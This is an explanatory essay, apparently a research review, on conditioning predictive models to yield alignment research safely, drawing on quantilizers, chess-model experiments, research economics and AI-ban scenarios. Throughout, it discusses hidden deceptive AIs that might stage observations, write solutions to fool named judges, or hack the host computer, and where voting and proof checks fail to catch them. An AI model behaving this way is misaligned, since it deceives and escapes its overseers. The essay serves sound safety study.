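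Suppose the user names a real mathematician of one-in-a-million ability, and the predictor gives that person a 1 in 20 chance of publishing on alignment within two years. With the same prior as before, the chance of an AI author is about 0.2%, compared with 99% for an invented author of the same ability.

Jermyn makes a similar distinction in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A model given a mild demand for ability can play an extremely capable biologist who is probably alive today. Given a stronger demand, it may play a biologist so capable that no such person is likely to exist, a deceptive AI pretending to be one, or the original biologist having their best insight on the best day of their life. So a user who names a real person can get that person's usual standard of work without asking for anything very improbable, but asking for their best work ever is again asking for something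 improbable.

Naming an author has other limits. A brilliant mathematician who has never worked on alignment may write a mediocre first paper about it, and a good predictor will predict that mediocre paper. Someone else could also have put the name on the document, since a byline is only an observation. And the method can't provide an author more capable than the people who are already known. Naming an institution works similarly, but its staff vary in ability, so the predictor has less information about the author. Listing a named person's prizes does very little harm but also adds very little information, because the predictor already has that information.

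The user can also name the judges and leave the author unspecified. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* includes the option of asking for a paper with an alignment solution that "persons X, Y, and Z" approve with high confidence. If the predicted world has no hidden AI, the approval of good researchers makes a flawed solution less likely. Naming the judges doesn't make the request less probable, since they exist, but their approval is as improbable as a solution good enough to convince them. A hidden AI could write a solution specifically to convince them.

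However the user asks, the predictor returns only text. Lucassen and Hubinger note that the user can't get a researcher's unwritten skill this way, such as a sense for which problems are worth working on. They suggest a long interview with a great researcher as one way to put some of that skill into writing.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this trade-off in 2015. Taylor was looking for an alternative to AI systems that pursue a goal as far as they can. Such a system might crash the stock market while trying to make money on it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*. It needs a base distribution, such as all the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction.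 A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the best tenth of actions, limits harm because it makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of acting like the human. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. If one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution would be disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of a 0.1-quantilizer's actions would be, and at most one in ten of a 0.001-quantilizer's.

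Selecting the best 0.1% of outputs is nearly the same as requiring a 1-in-1,000 author, and the limit of 10% is close to the table's 9%. With a fraction of one in 10,000, the limit is 100%, so it doesn't guarantee anything.

Jermyn observes that a predictor of human text could supply the base distribution, which nobody knows how to write down. To get a 0.001-quantilizer, a user could sample about 1,000 answers and keep the best one. Jermyn doubts that this is worth doing, because the answers become more dangerous as they become more powerful, and 1,000 runs of the model give only about ten bits of selection (equivalent to halving the set of possible answers ten times). One commenter replied that the comparison should be with systems that aren't predictors at all, since quantilizers were meant to be safer than those. Another pointed out that the quantilizer's guarantee fails if there is no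 limit to how much worse an action can be than it looks. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist.

Having a person read and rank the answers creates a further problem, because the guarantee covers only the one answer the quantilizer returns and the reader sees all 1,000. If each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a hidden AI, the reader has a roughly 10% chance of seeing at least one such answer. An automatic ranking would avoid this, but it would need a reliable measure of how good alignment research is.

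*RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) argues that a language model such as GPT-3 already acts as a quantilizer when given an ordinary prompt, and that its fraction is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. It concludes that the guarantee is very weak, since that probability is tiny for most prompts. The guarantee is indeed weak, because it has to hold even if every bad output is concentrated in the few cases where exactly that prompt occurs. The actual risk can be much lower than the guarantee allows, since most of the improbability comes from the prompt's exact wording, which doesn't make a hidden AI more likely.

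MIRI's summary lists other weaknesses of quantilizers. They do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. They also depend heavily on the base distribution. For a predictor, this means that much depends on whether human authors really wrote the outputs it is sampling from.

### Chess models that play at a chosen level

Chess is a convenient way to test whether a model can predict authors of different abilities, because websites store enormous numbers of games and every player has a rating that goes up with wins and down with losses. On Lichess, a free chess site, the average rating was 1525 in 2020, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

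McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine chess models called Maia on human games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They tested every model on about 500,000 positions from each band, excluding openings and rushed moves. Each Maia was best at predicting moves by players rated near those it was trained on. When the researchers weakened Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, by limiting how far ahead it could look, it became worse at predicting almost everyone, including weak players. Weak players make particular kinds of mistakes, and a program has to learn those mistakes to predict their moves well.

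This fits the claim that a good predictor reproduces its author's errors, although the experiment measured how well the models predicted moves, not how well they played. It also used separate models instead of conditioning one model on different authors. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later system that covers all the skill levels with a single model. That model predicted moves better than Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 for almost every combination of player and opponent.

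*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, Allie, that comes closer to a request for an abler author. Allie was trained on 91 million Lichess games. Each game in its training data starts with the two players' ratings, so a user can set the strength of the player it predicts. The researchers had versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Without search, Allie could not keep up with opponents rated above about 2000, even though their ratings were part of its input. The researchers then added search, so that Allie examined possible continuations before moving, and examined more of them in positions where it predicted that a human would think for longer. This version stayed within 49 rating points of its opponents on average, for ratings from 1000 to 2600, and it played about evenly with players rated 2500.

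Without search, therefore, the predictor's own ability limited how well it could predict strong players' moves. The request was for a strong author, but one quick pass through the model wasn't enough to work out what such a player would do. Search helped by adding computation, although a program that searches for winning moves is no longer purely predicting. Even a 2500 player isn't very rare by the standards of the table above, since about one in 250 Lichess players is rated that high.

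The Chess-GPT experiments in Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) separate the two limits in another way. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter model on the moves of 16 million games, without ratings, and it still learned to estimate the players' skill. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% when given an untrained model's activity. Karvonen then averaged the trained model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played.

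| Starting position | Unchanged model | With skill added | With skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are win rates over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, rated around 1300. In normal games the change hardly helped. Karvonen suggests this is because the average player in the training data was already better than the model. In games that began with 20 random moves, the change raised the win rate to about 2.6 times its former level. One explanation is that random moves look like bad players' moves, so the unchanged model predicted more bad moves.

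If that explanation is right, the model could have played better, but its evidence about the author led it to predict weaker play. A request for an abler author should help most in this situation. Similarly, a clumsy prompt might lead a language model to predict the work of a poor researcher, and better evidence about the author would then recover ability the model already has. The same evidence helps very little when the model is already working near its limit, as in the normal games.

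### Asking for a score above the data

A user might also ask for a higher score than anyone in the training data achieved. Allie represents a rating as a mixture of a "weak" signal (500) and a "strong" signal (3000). The formula would accept a rating of 3500 and return a mixture with 120% of the strong signal and minus 20% of the weak one. But if no player in the data has that rating, training hasn't determined how the model should respond to this mixture. It might play slightly better or play nonsense. Karvonen found that too large a skill adjustment makes Chess-GPT output illegal moves and random characters.

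A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses models that learn from recorded scores, such as those from the video game Breakout. A user can condition such a model on a score in the top 5% of the recorded scores, which makes it a quantilizer without any separate ranking. To exceed those scores, the commenter proposes adding the model's own games to the data, so that the top 5% rises over time. The same might work for research. The user would keep asking for a pretty good biologist, and the biology that the model produces in response would improve.

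Jermyn thought this might be better than asking for a superhuman biologist directly, but didn't find it very comforting, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. A more basic difficulty with predicting an AI-free world is that once the model learns from its own output, some of the authors in its training data are AIs.

Research also lacks anything like a chess rating or a Breakout score. A paper has at most indirect signs of quality, such as the prizes its author has won. The commenter notes that describing work as Nobel Prize-winning works a little like a score, because it shows the model what good researchers produce. But prizes reward influence and luck as well as ability, and they often come decades after the work. A user who asks for an outstanding alignment researcher may have no test comparable to chess, where a player who sets the rating to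 2500 can find out within a few games whether the model plays at that level.

### Doing better than every author in the data

A model can also outperform all the people it learned from without anyone asking for an abler author. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games from 2023, leaving out players above a chosen rating. They gave the models no ratings and tested each one in 300 games against Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players.

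The improvement comes from how the program picks moves. A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation, and the program normally picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and close to zero the program almost always takes the most probable continuation. Suppose 40 of 100 beginners would find the right move in some position, and the other 60 would make ten different mistakes, six people each. A randomly chosen beginner will probably go wrong, but the most common choice is correct, and a low temperature selects it, as a vote among the beginners would.

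Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that their models need a low temperature to outperform the experts they imitate. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer, a perfect imitator at normal temperature performs exactly as well as the experts' average, so it can't beat the best of them. In the experiments, too, the models outperformed the experts only at low temperature. The gains came mostly from a small number of chess positions where avoiding a blunder matters a lot.

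The vote fails when everyone makes the same mistake. To explain the third model, the researchers say that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player with random errors. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the third model's data were less varied. The researchers write that their results show only the removal of errors, and are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

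Lowering the temperature modestly improves a request at little risk. It adds no unlikely observation, so it doesn't lower the request's natural probability. (A predictor does continue from its own earlier text, so many pages without a human slip could eventually look like the work of an AI.) Lowering the temperature should help most with careless errors in a long derivation. It won't help with a false assumption that most alignment researchers share, because the vote will favour that assumption.

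Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this and two other ways a model can outperform the experts who wrote its training data. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on paragraphs by those experts. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common.

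In another experiment, each expert had a speciality and knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to answering everything, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. The model can therefore avoid mistakes that most people share by following the specialists on their own subject. This would work less well for subjects on which confident outsiders write more than the specialists do.

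Combining knowledge was harder. The researchers asked questions that needed two facts from different specialities, so that no single expert could answer them. For example, answering where a book's author was born might take one expert who knows who wrote the book and another who knows where that writer was born. The model could supply nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%.

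These questions are much simpler than research, and a few experts could have answered them by talking to each other. The models therefore did better than any one of their authors, but no better than a group of humans could. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which a hard research problem may well require.

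## Asking for more researchers

A user can ask for more authors of ordinary ability instead of an abler author. The user can describe a single world where far more people work on alignment and ask for their results, or run the predictor many times, give each run a different part of the problem, and combine the answers. Researchers in a single world can read each other's papers and divide the work among themselves. With separate runs, the user has to divide the work and pass results between researchers, and every run adds another chance that the predicted author is an AI.

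### Why a larger field is believable

Asking for a larger field means asking the predictor to assume more effort, which is much more plausible than success. A government can multiply its spending on a subject without anyone discovering anything. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs) and the Apollo moon programme combined. A predictor trained on recent text therefore has a good example of large sums going into one technical field for ordinary human reasons.

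The example is an imperfect match because companies invest in AI to make a profit, and alignment research would produce little to sell in a world that bans AI. But governments funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo without expecting a profit. People frightened enough to ban AI would also be more likely to pay for alignment research than people in the real world are. The ban and the funding should therefore be more likely to occur together than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

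Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 20 chance to a hundredfold increase in the field happening naturally. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a human author is 83% if the predictor's prior probability of no hidden AI is 0.99, and 98% if it is 0.999. The request doesn't need to specify the cause of the increase, since an accident, an election or a rich donor could start one.

Finding researchers takes longer than finding money. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. A field of 1,000 people could reach 100,000 much faster by recruiting from other fields, but a field that is already large could not grow a hundredfold this way. *Conditioning Generative Models* includes a far bigger request, with much less precedent, in which humanity spends 2% of GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year) on alignment. At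 today's level of output, this would be more than two trillion dollars a year, enough to employ millions of researchers.

### Why output grows more slowly than the number of researchers

Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do and then combine their results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains how research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many cars, but a second team that repeats the first team's research produces the same paper again, which adds almost nothing.

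Growth economists use a research production function to describe how a field's output depends on its number of researchers. In its simplest form, the amount of research a field produces in a year is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) measures how well the field uses additional people. Doubling the output takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. With 100 times as many researchers, a field produces 10 times as much at λ = 0.5 and about 32 times as much at λ = 0.75.

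*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) discusses λ under the heading "Stepping on Toes". Researchers duplicate each other's work, and a field that hires quickly has to take less talented people. Both effects should be worse if a field doubles in a year than if it grows gradually, so a user does better to ask for a gradual expansion if the request allows enough time. The paper measures research effort by spending, adjusted for wages, which already gives less weight to less talented (and so lower-paid) recruits. λ would be lower if it simply counted researchers.

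Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. In earlier growth models, more research brings faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the history of industrialised economies, where research effort rose enormously while growth rates stayed roughly level. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips, where doubling chip density every two years takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. That figure compares researchers at different dates, so it doesn't show how much a hundred times as many researchers would achieve today.

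These two effects are hard to separate using historical data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model from Jones to AI research. In this model, the growth rate of the level of technology, A, is proportional to N^λ / A^β, where N is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology grows at a steady rate, N^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. The growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers is then λ/β, so we can estimate only this ratio from a history of steady growth.

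The ratio of λ to β doesn't determine how much more a larger field would produce. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a ratio of 1.25 from earlier work on software, assumes that λ is 0.4, and calculates that β is 0.32. A λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.6 would fit the ratio equally well, but a field a hundred times larger would then produce about 32 times as much, instead of about 6 times. Another calculation in *GATE* uses a λ of 0.14, at which a hundred times the effort wouldn't even double the output.

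Other evidence does not settle the value of λ either. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus, and use 1 as their main assumption and 3/4 as a check. They mention one economist who considered values above 1, because researchers may also help each other. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the field had a tenth of its researchers, or if they all worked at a tenth of the speed. This is hard to reconcile with a λ of 0.14, which implies that losing nine tenths of the researchers would slow the field by only 28%.

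Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour but no more computing power for experiments. Forethought estimates that progress in AI software would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The median corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. Having 900 times as many human researchers with the same equipment would probably speed up progress less, because part of the AIs' extra labour comes from faster thinking, which doesn't cause duplicated work. But a real funding surge would also pay for equipment, and theoretical work needs little of it.

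All these estimates concern technology in general or AI software. Alignment research could have a higher λ if it has many neglected questions that people can work on separately, or a lower one if everything depends on a few difficult ideas. Trammell also doubts that λ stays constant as a field grows. In the standard formula, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, but Trammell argues that at any given time a field can use only so many researchers, depending on its tools for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Trammell thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers limited progress more than the tools did. They may not keep up with a field that grows a hundredfold in ten years.

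### The limit set by serial work

Some research has to happen in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Trammell gives the example of engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. They have to find an improvement, put it in place, test it, and repeat several times, so no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes.

Suppose a project would take the present field ten years, two of them for serial work and eight for work that people can divide. At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold field finishes the divisible part in 0.8 years, so the whole project takes 2.8 years and the overall speed-up is about 3.6. At λ = 0.75 the divisible part takes three months and the overall speed-up is about 4.4. The project can never take less than two years, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. In general, if s is the serial share, the speed-up is

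1 / (s + (1 − s) / N^λ)

where N is now the size of the field compared with the present one. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the speed-up for the divisible work, and the figure in brackets is for the whole project when a fifth of it is serial.

| Size of field | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 (1.9) | 3.2 (2.2) | 5.6 (2.9) |
| 100 times | 6.3 (3.1) | 10 (3.6) | 32 (4.4) |
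| 1,000 times | 16 (4.0) | 32 (4.4) | 178 (4.9) |

With a fifth of the work serial, the uncertainty about λ matters much less. A hundredfold field is between 3 and 4.5 times as fast for all three values, and another tenfold increase adds less than one to the speed-up. A user who would have to make the request much less believable to get from 100 times to 1,000 times should probably not bother. The serial share matters more, and nobody knows what it is for alignment. If it is a twentieth, the limit is 20, and if it is half, the limit is 2. (An estimate of λ from historical data may already include some of the time people spent waiting for each other's results, in which case the formula is slightly too pessimistic.)

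Better tools can make serial work divisible. In Trammell's factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. A user could ask for a world with such tools, but only if the tools are likely to exist without advanced AI.

### Many separate worlds

The user can also leave the field at its normal size and take many *samples*, which are separate runs of the predictor. Jermyn describes three procedures for this, each covering about five years of research.

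The user can *generate* research by asking for a copy of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, as it will be five years from now. This request doesn't require anything unlikely to happen. If somebody is too likely to build a deceptive AI within five years, the user can ask for a copy from fewer years ahead.

To *direct* research, the user adds observations that show researchers spending more time on the questions the user considers most important. Jermyn expects such a mild change to add little risk, and it may greatly increase the amount of useful work.

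To *ask what to ask*, the user lets the five years pass and then asks what the researchers regret. Jermyn's example is a note by Paul Christiano, dated 2027 and titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". The user might disagree with the note, but would learn about the problems with several lines of research without trying them all.

Jermyn suggests using all three together. The user generates many possible futures, directs some of them towards important topics, and uses the researchers' regrets to choose the next questions. This lets the user learn from each answer without presenting it to the next predicted world as existing research, which would make the request much less believable.

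Jermyn designed these procedures in 2022 for predictions of the real future, which is now a poor source of human work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A copy of the Alignment Forum from 2031 would very likely contain a lot of AI-written research, so every sample would need a condition such as a ban on AI, which adds risk.

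Running the same request many times wastes effort. The researchers in each sample start with the same knowledge and don't know what was done in the other samples, so they will often try the same promising ideas first. Trammell has a similar worry about teams of copies of one AI, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Directing each sample to a different question avoids much of the duplication, but someone has to divide the problem. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the predictor for good ways to divide alignment research.

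Even dividing a problem perfectly doesn't help with steps that must be done in order. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that parallel samples add research capacity only for the parts of the problem that people can separate. A hundred samples of five years each contain 500 years of the field's work, but no result can build on more than five years of earlier work in its sample.

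### How the risk adds up

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of containing an AI's output, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. For 100 samples, it is about 63%. Hubinger and colleagues give the general rule that a user can take about 1/p samples, where p is the chance per sample, before expecting one from a deceptive AI. If one such output is enough to cause a disaster, the total risk matters more than the risk per sample.

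To keep the total risk of 100 samples at 10%, the risk per sample has to be about 0.1%. If the predictor's prior probability of a hidden AI is one in 1,000, the user can't ask for anything unusual. If it is one in 10,000, each request can have a natural probability as low as about 0.1.

This allows a rough comparison with the larger field, using a prior of one in 1,000 and ignoring the effect of the AI ban, which both methods need. A single request for a hundredfold field with a natural probability of 1 in 20 carries a 2% risk and gives 10 to 32 times the output on divisible work. A hundred ordinary samples carry a total risk of about 10% and could give up to 100 times the output, but only if the user divides the problem perfectly. The larger field looks better unless the problem divides very cleanly or λ is low.

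The samples may not be independent, though. The predictor may have enough information to settle whether a certain kind of world contains a deceptive AI, even if the user is unsure. Suppose the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor assigns all its probability to an AI author, and a 99% chance that it assigns all of it to a human one. Then either every sample comes from an AI or none does, and the total risk stays at 1% however many samples the user takes.

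The truth is probably between these cases. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the predictor assigns a probability of 0.1% to an AI author, and a 10% chance that it assigns 9.1%. The risk from a single sample is still 1%, but the risk from 100 samples is about 19%, far less than 63%.

Lucassen and Hubinger expect this kind of correlation because they think a predictor will be much less uncertain about the world than its users are. They add that a hidden AI could weaken the correlation by leaving no traces on the internet. The predictor learns about the world through the internet, so it would stay uncertain whether such an AI exists. The average probability of a hidden AI doesn't change, but the predictor now has to pick separately in each sample whether one exists, which makes the risks more independent. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how much a predictor could find out about an AI that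 is trying to hide.

The amount of correlation can decide how many samples are worth taking. In an example from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, people expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect advanced AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the chance of solving alignment first is about 8%. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten samples would save five years of work and 100 samples would save ten, and that each sample has a 1% risk that ruins everything. The chance of success is then:

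| Samples | Years saved | Independent risks | Perfectly correlated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 18% | 50% |

The user should stop well before 100 samples if the risks are independent, even though the extra research is useful, but should keep going if the risks are perfectly correlated. Ten samples are much better than none in both cases.

### Voting across samples

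Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the accumulated risk with a majority vote, in which the user asks each question several times and accepts the most common answer. If the user asks three times and each run has an independent 1% chance of an AI author, the chance that AIs wrote at least two of the three answers is about 0.03%. Over 100 questions, the chance that AIs wrote most of the answers to at least one question is about 3%. If the user asked each question only once, the chance that AIs wrote at least one answer would be about 63%.

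But the user now needs 300 runs instead of 100, which raises the chance that at least one contains an AI's output to 95%. Voting is therefore safe only if an AI's output does no harm when it loses the vote. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might do harm, for example if the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computer the model runs on. Voting also doesn't reduce perfectly correlated risks, because in that case either all three answers come from AIs or none do.

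A vote also needs answers that a computer can compare. Numbers and yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but two good research papers on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. If a person has to read the papers to decide which ones agree, that person also reads the AI's paper. If the human researchers disagree, as they often do about open problems, two AIs with the same aim could win a vote with only two answers out of five.

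*Conditioning Generative Models* proposes a looser comparison for long documents. The user requests several versions of an alignment textbook, each from a world with a slightly different history, budget and set of restrictions, and checks them against each other. The user also runs the proofs in each textbook through a proof checker built in the real world. Jermyn expected this to catch obvious failures, such as a world whose researchers ran out of time and were confused about the answer. It would help less against an AI that writes a correct proof of a theorem that doesn't guarantee safety.

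## Asking for more years

If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than a five-year sample allows, the user has to ask for a later document. By then, the people in that world have had more time to do the research, but also more time to build an AI.

### Work that has to happen in order

Extra equipment, like extra researchers, doesn't shorten serial work. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, as Trammell points out, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens any single experiment.

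Theory can be even slower. Before researchers can ask a good question, somebody may have to invent the concepts for it, and slightly wrong concepts can hold a field back for decades. The people who replace those concepts are often newcomers who have learned the old theory well enough to see its faults but haven't built a career on it. Suppose alignment needs three such replacements, and each takes twenty years to invent, teach and find the faults in. The whole process takes about sixty years. A field of a million people has more newcomers than a field of a thousand and might get through each round somewhat faster, but not a thousand times faster.

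Many alignment researchers can test existing AI models at the same time, but it is probably harder to split up the work of figuring out what it would take to give any AI a goal that it keeps. Researchers in a world without advanced AI have none to test, so they have to rely more on theory. The share of their work that has to be done one step after another is therefore probably larger than it is for researchers in the real world.

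### The risk in each year

A user who asks for more years has to worry about an AI that somebody builds during the predicted years, as well as a hidden AI that existed from the start. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of a user who sets only weak conditions and asks for 1,000 years of history. The people in that world would probably build a misaligned AI without having solved alignment, and that AI would then write the output. Asking for only ten years might be fine.

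If the chance that somebody builds advanced AI is r each year, the chance that the world still has none after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 2% a year, that chance is 90% after five years, 36% after 50 years and about 1 in 600 million after 1,000 years. A 90% chance of remaining without advanced AI for 1,000 years would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

The 2% is only an illustration. It is far too low for the real world of 2026, where companies already have very capable models, but it could describe a world where something has set AI back. The risk would also probably change from year to year, since knowledge spreads and computers get cheaper. Hubinger and colleagues add that the two sources of risk interact, because more AIs probably exist the further ahead the user asks, so a less surprising observation is enough to make one of them the likely author.

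The chance of a human author also depends on which document the user requests. Suppose a user asks for a full solution to alignment, dated 50 years ahead, in a world with a 2% yearly risk. Suppose humans working without AI would have a 10% chance of publishing something that looks like a full solution by then, and any AI would be sure to publish one. The chance of a human author is then about 5%, compared with 36% for a document that would exist in either case, such as the field's latest review article. Asking for whatever the researchers have found is therefore much safer than asking for a full solution.

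### Conditions that slow AI

To get more than a few years, the user has to add observations that make AI harder to build. Jermyn's mildest suggestion is that the United States bans the export of designs for machine learning chips. American companies design most of these chips and have them made abroad, so production would stop until new factories opened in the United States. Jermyn thought this quite believable, given the country's history of protectionism, and expected it to gain a few years. The United States did restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few months after Jermyn wrote this, and AI development continued. A likely condition may therefore not slow AI much.

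Hubinger and colleagues list harsher events, including a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a steep rise in the price of computing and a collapse of interest in AI. These happen only in the prediction, so the user doesn't have to want them. The most extreme event on the list is a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. Such a war would probably give researchers more years than an export ban would, but the survivors would have less money, fewer colleagues and poorer libraries, so they would get less done each year.

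A deliberate ban doesn't have this drawback. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe one in some detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose legal prohibitions on dangerous AI research, with several methods of verification. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. In a summary of the same proposal, MIRI recommends designing the halt to last for decades and expects it to become harder to enforce as hardware spreads.

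This gives the predictor a believable story about how a ban could start. It does less to keep AIs out of the predicted documents, because the agreement aims to stop research towards superintelligence. A world that adopted it in 2026 might keep the AI models it already had, and those models can write research papers. To exclude them, the user would have to ask for a stricter ban, which is less likely.

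Jermyn's last suggestion is a change in what people want. A religion that finds dignity only in the products of human work might spread, and its followers might put their efforts into something like exploring space in person instead of building AI. Few people would then want to build an AI, whereas a law has to hold back people who do. Such a change could in principle last much longer than a shortage of chips, but it is much less likely to happen.

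### Slowing AI before changing society

In Jermyn's plan, the user first makes AI unlikely for some years, then uses those years to turn civilisation away from building it, and only then asks for thousands of years of alignment research. This order lowers the chance that an AI caused the change in society.

Suppose the new religion takes twenty years to spread and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so naturally. If the risk of somebody building an AI is 2% a year, about a third of worlds have one by then. If one in 100 of those AIs would stage such a religion, then an AI is behind it in about 83% of the worlds where it spreads. Now suppose a disaster has destroyed the chip factories and cut the yearly risk to 0.02%. Only 0.4% of worlds then have an AI after twenty years, and the chance that one is behind the religion falls to about 4%.

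These figures leave out the risk that an AI was already hidden before the disaster, and putting the steps in the right order doesn't reduce that risk. If the disaster and the religion are independent, their natural probabilities multiply, so when each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the combination the user asks for has a probability of 1 in a million.

Jermyn suggests using the first few years to search, perhaps a month at a time, for a likely and entirely human path away from AI. This can reveal paths that the user would not have thought of. But each choice makes the whole path less likely. If the user picks an outcome with a 90% probability every month for ten years, the whole path has a probability of about three in a million.

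### The textbook from the year 4000

Jermyn's longest request, in *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes an imagined history. In the year 2000, humanity bans research that makes machine learning more capable. The law treats every chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance. Inspectors review optimisation software as strictly as aircraft software, and computers refuse to run unapproved programs. Humanity also spends 2% of GDP on alignment. These measures last 2,000 years. People occasionally break the ban, but none of them produces an AI with human-level abilities in any area that a set of tests covers. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs. Over the next century, others build proof checkers to verify it, and independent researchers read it. The user asks for the textbook's contents.

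The main attraction of asking for more years is that a solution is no longer surprising after 2,000 years. Suppose humans have a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving alignment in five years and a 90% chance in 2,000 years. A request for a five-year solution then asks the predictor to assume a very unlikely success, whereas in a 2,000-year request the success is likely and the improbable part is the ban on advanced AI.

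The limit on chips is so strict that enforcing the law would mean taking away nearly every computer in the world. Microprocessors had about 10,000 transistors in the mid-1970s, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 had thousands of times as many. The limit's great advantage is that if the law failed, people would first have to rebuild the chip industry. In real history, it took nearly fifty years to get from chips with 10,000 transistors to the first widely used AI chatbots. People who already knew that better chips were possible would probably be faster, but documents from the first years after the law failed should still have human authors.

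A ban in the past contradicts the model's training data, so Jermyn soon allowed only observations dated after that data ends. The ban then has to begin in the future and stay in place.

### What it costs for a ban to last

Suppose the predictor assigns a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden AI that would stage anything the user asks for. Suppose also that humans have a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a strict worldwide ban on their own, and that such a ban has a 1 in 100 chance of lasting for centuries. Out of ten million possible worlds, a hidden AI controls 1,000. Humans adopt the ban on their own in about 10,000 of the others, and it lasts for centuries in about 100 of those.

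If the user asks only for the ban, 1,000 of the 11,000 matching worlds have a hidden AI, which is a risk of about 9%. If the user adds newspapers and inspectors' reports showing that the ban held for centuries, only 1,100 worlds match, and 1,000 of them have a hidden AI, which raises the risk to about 91%.

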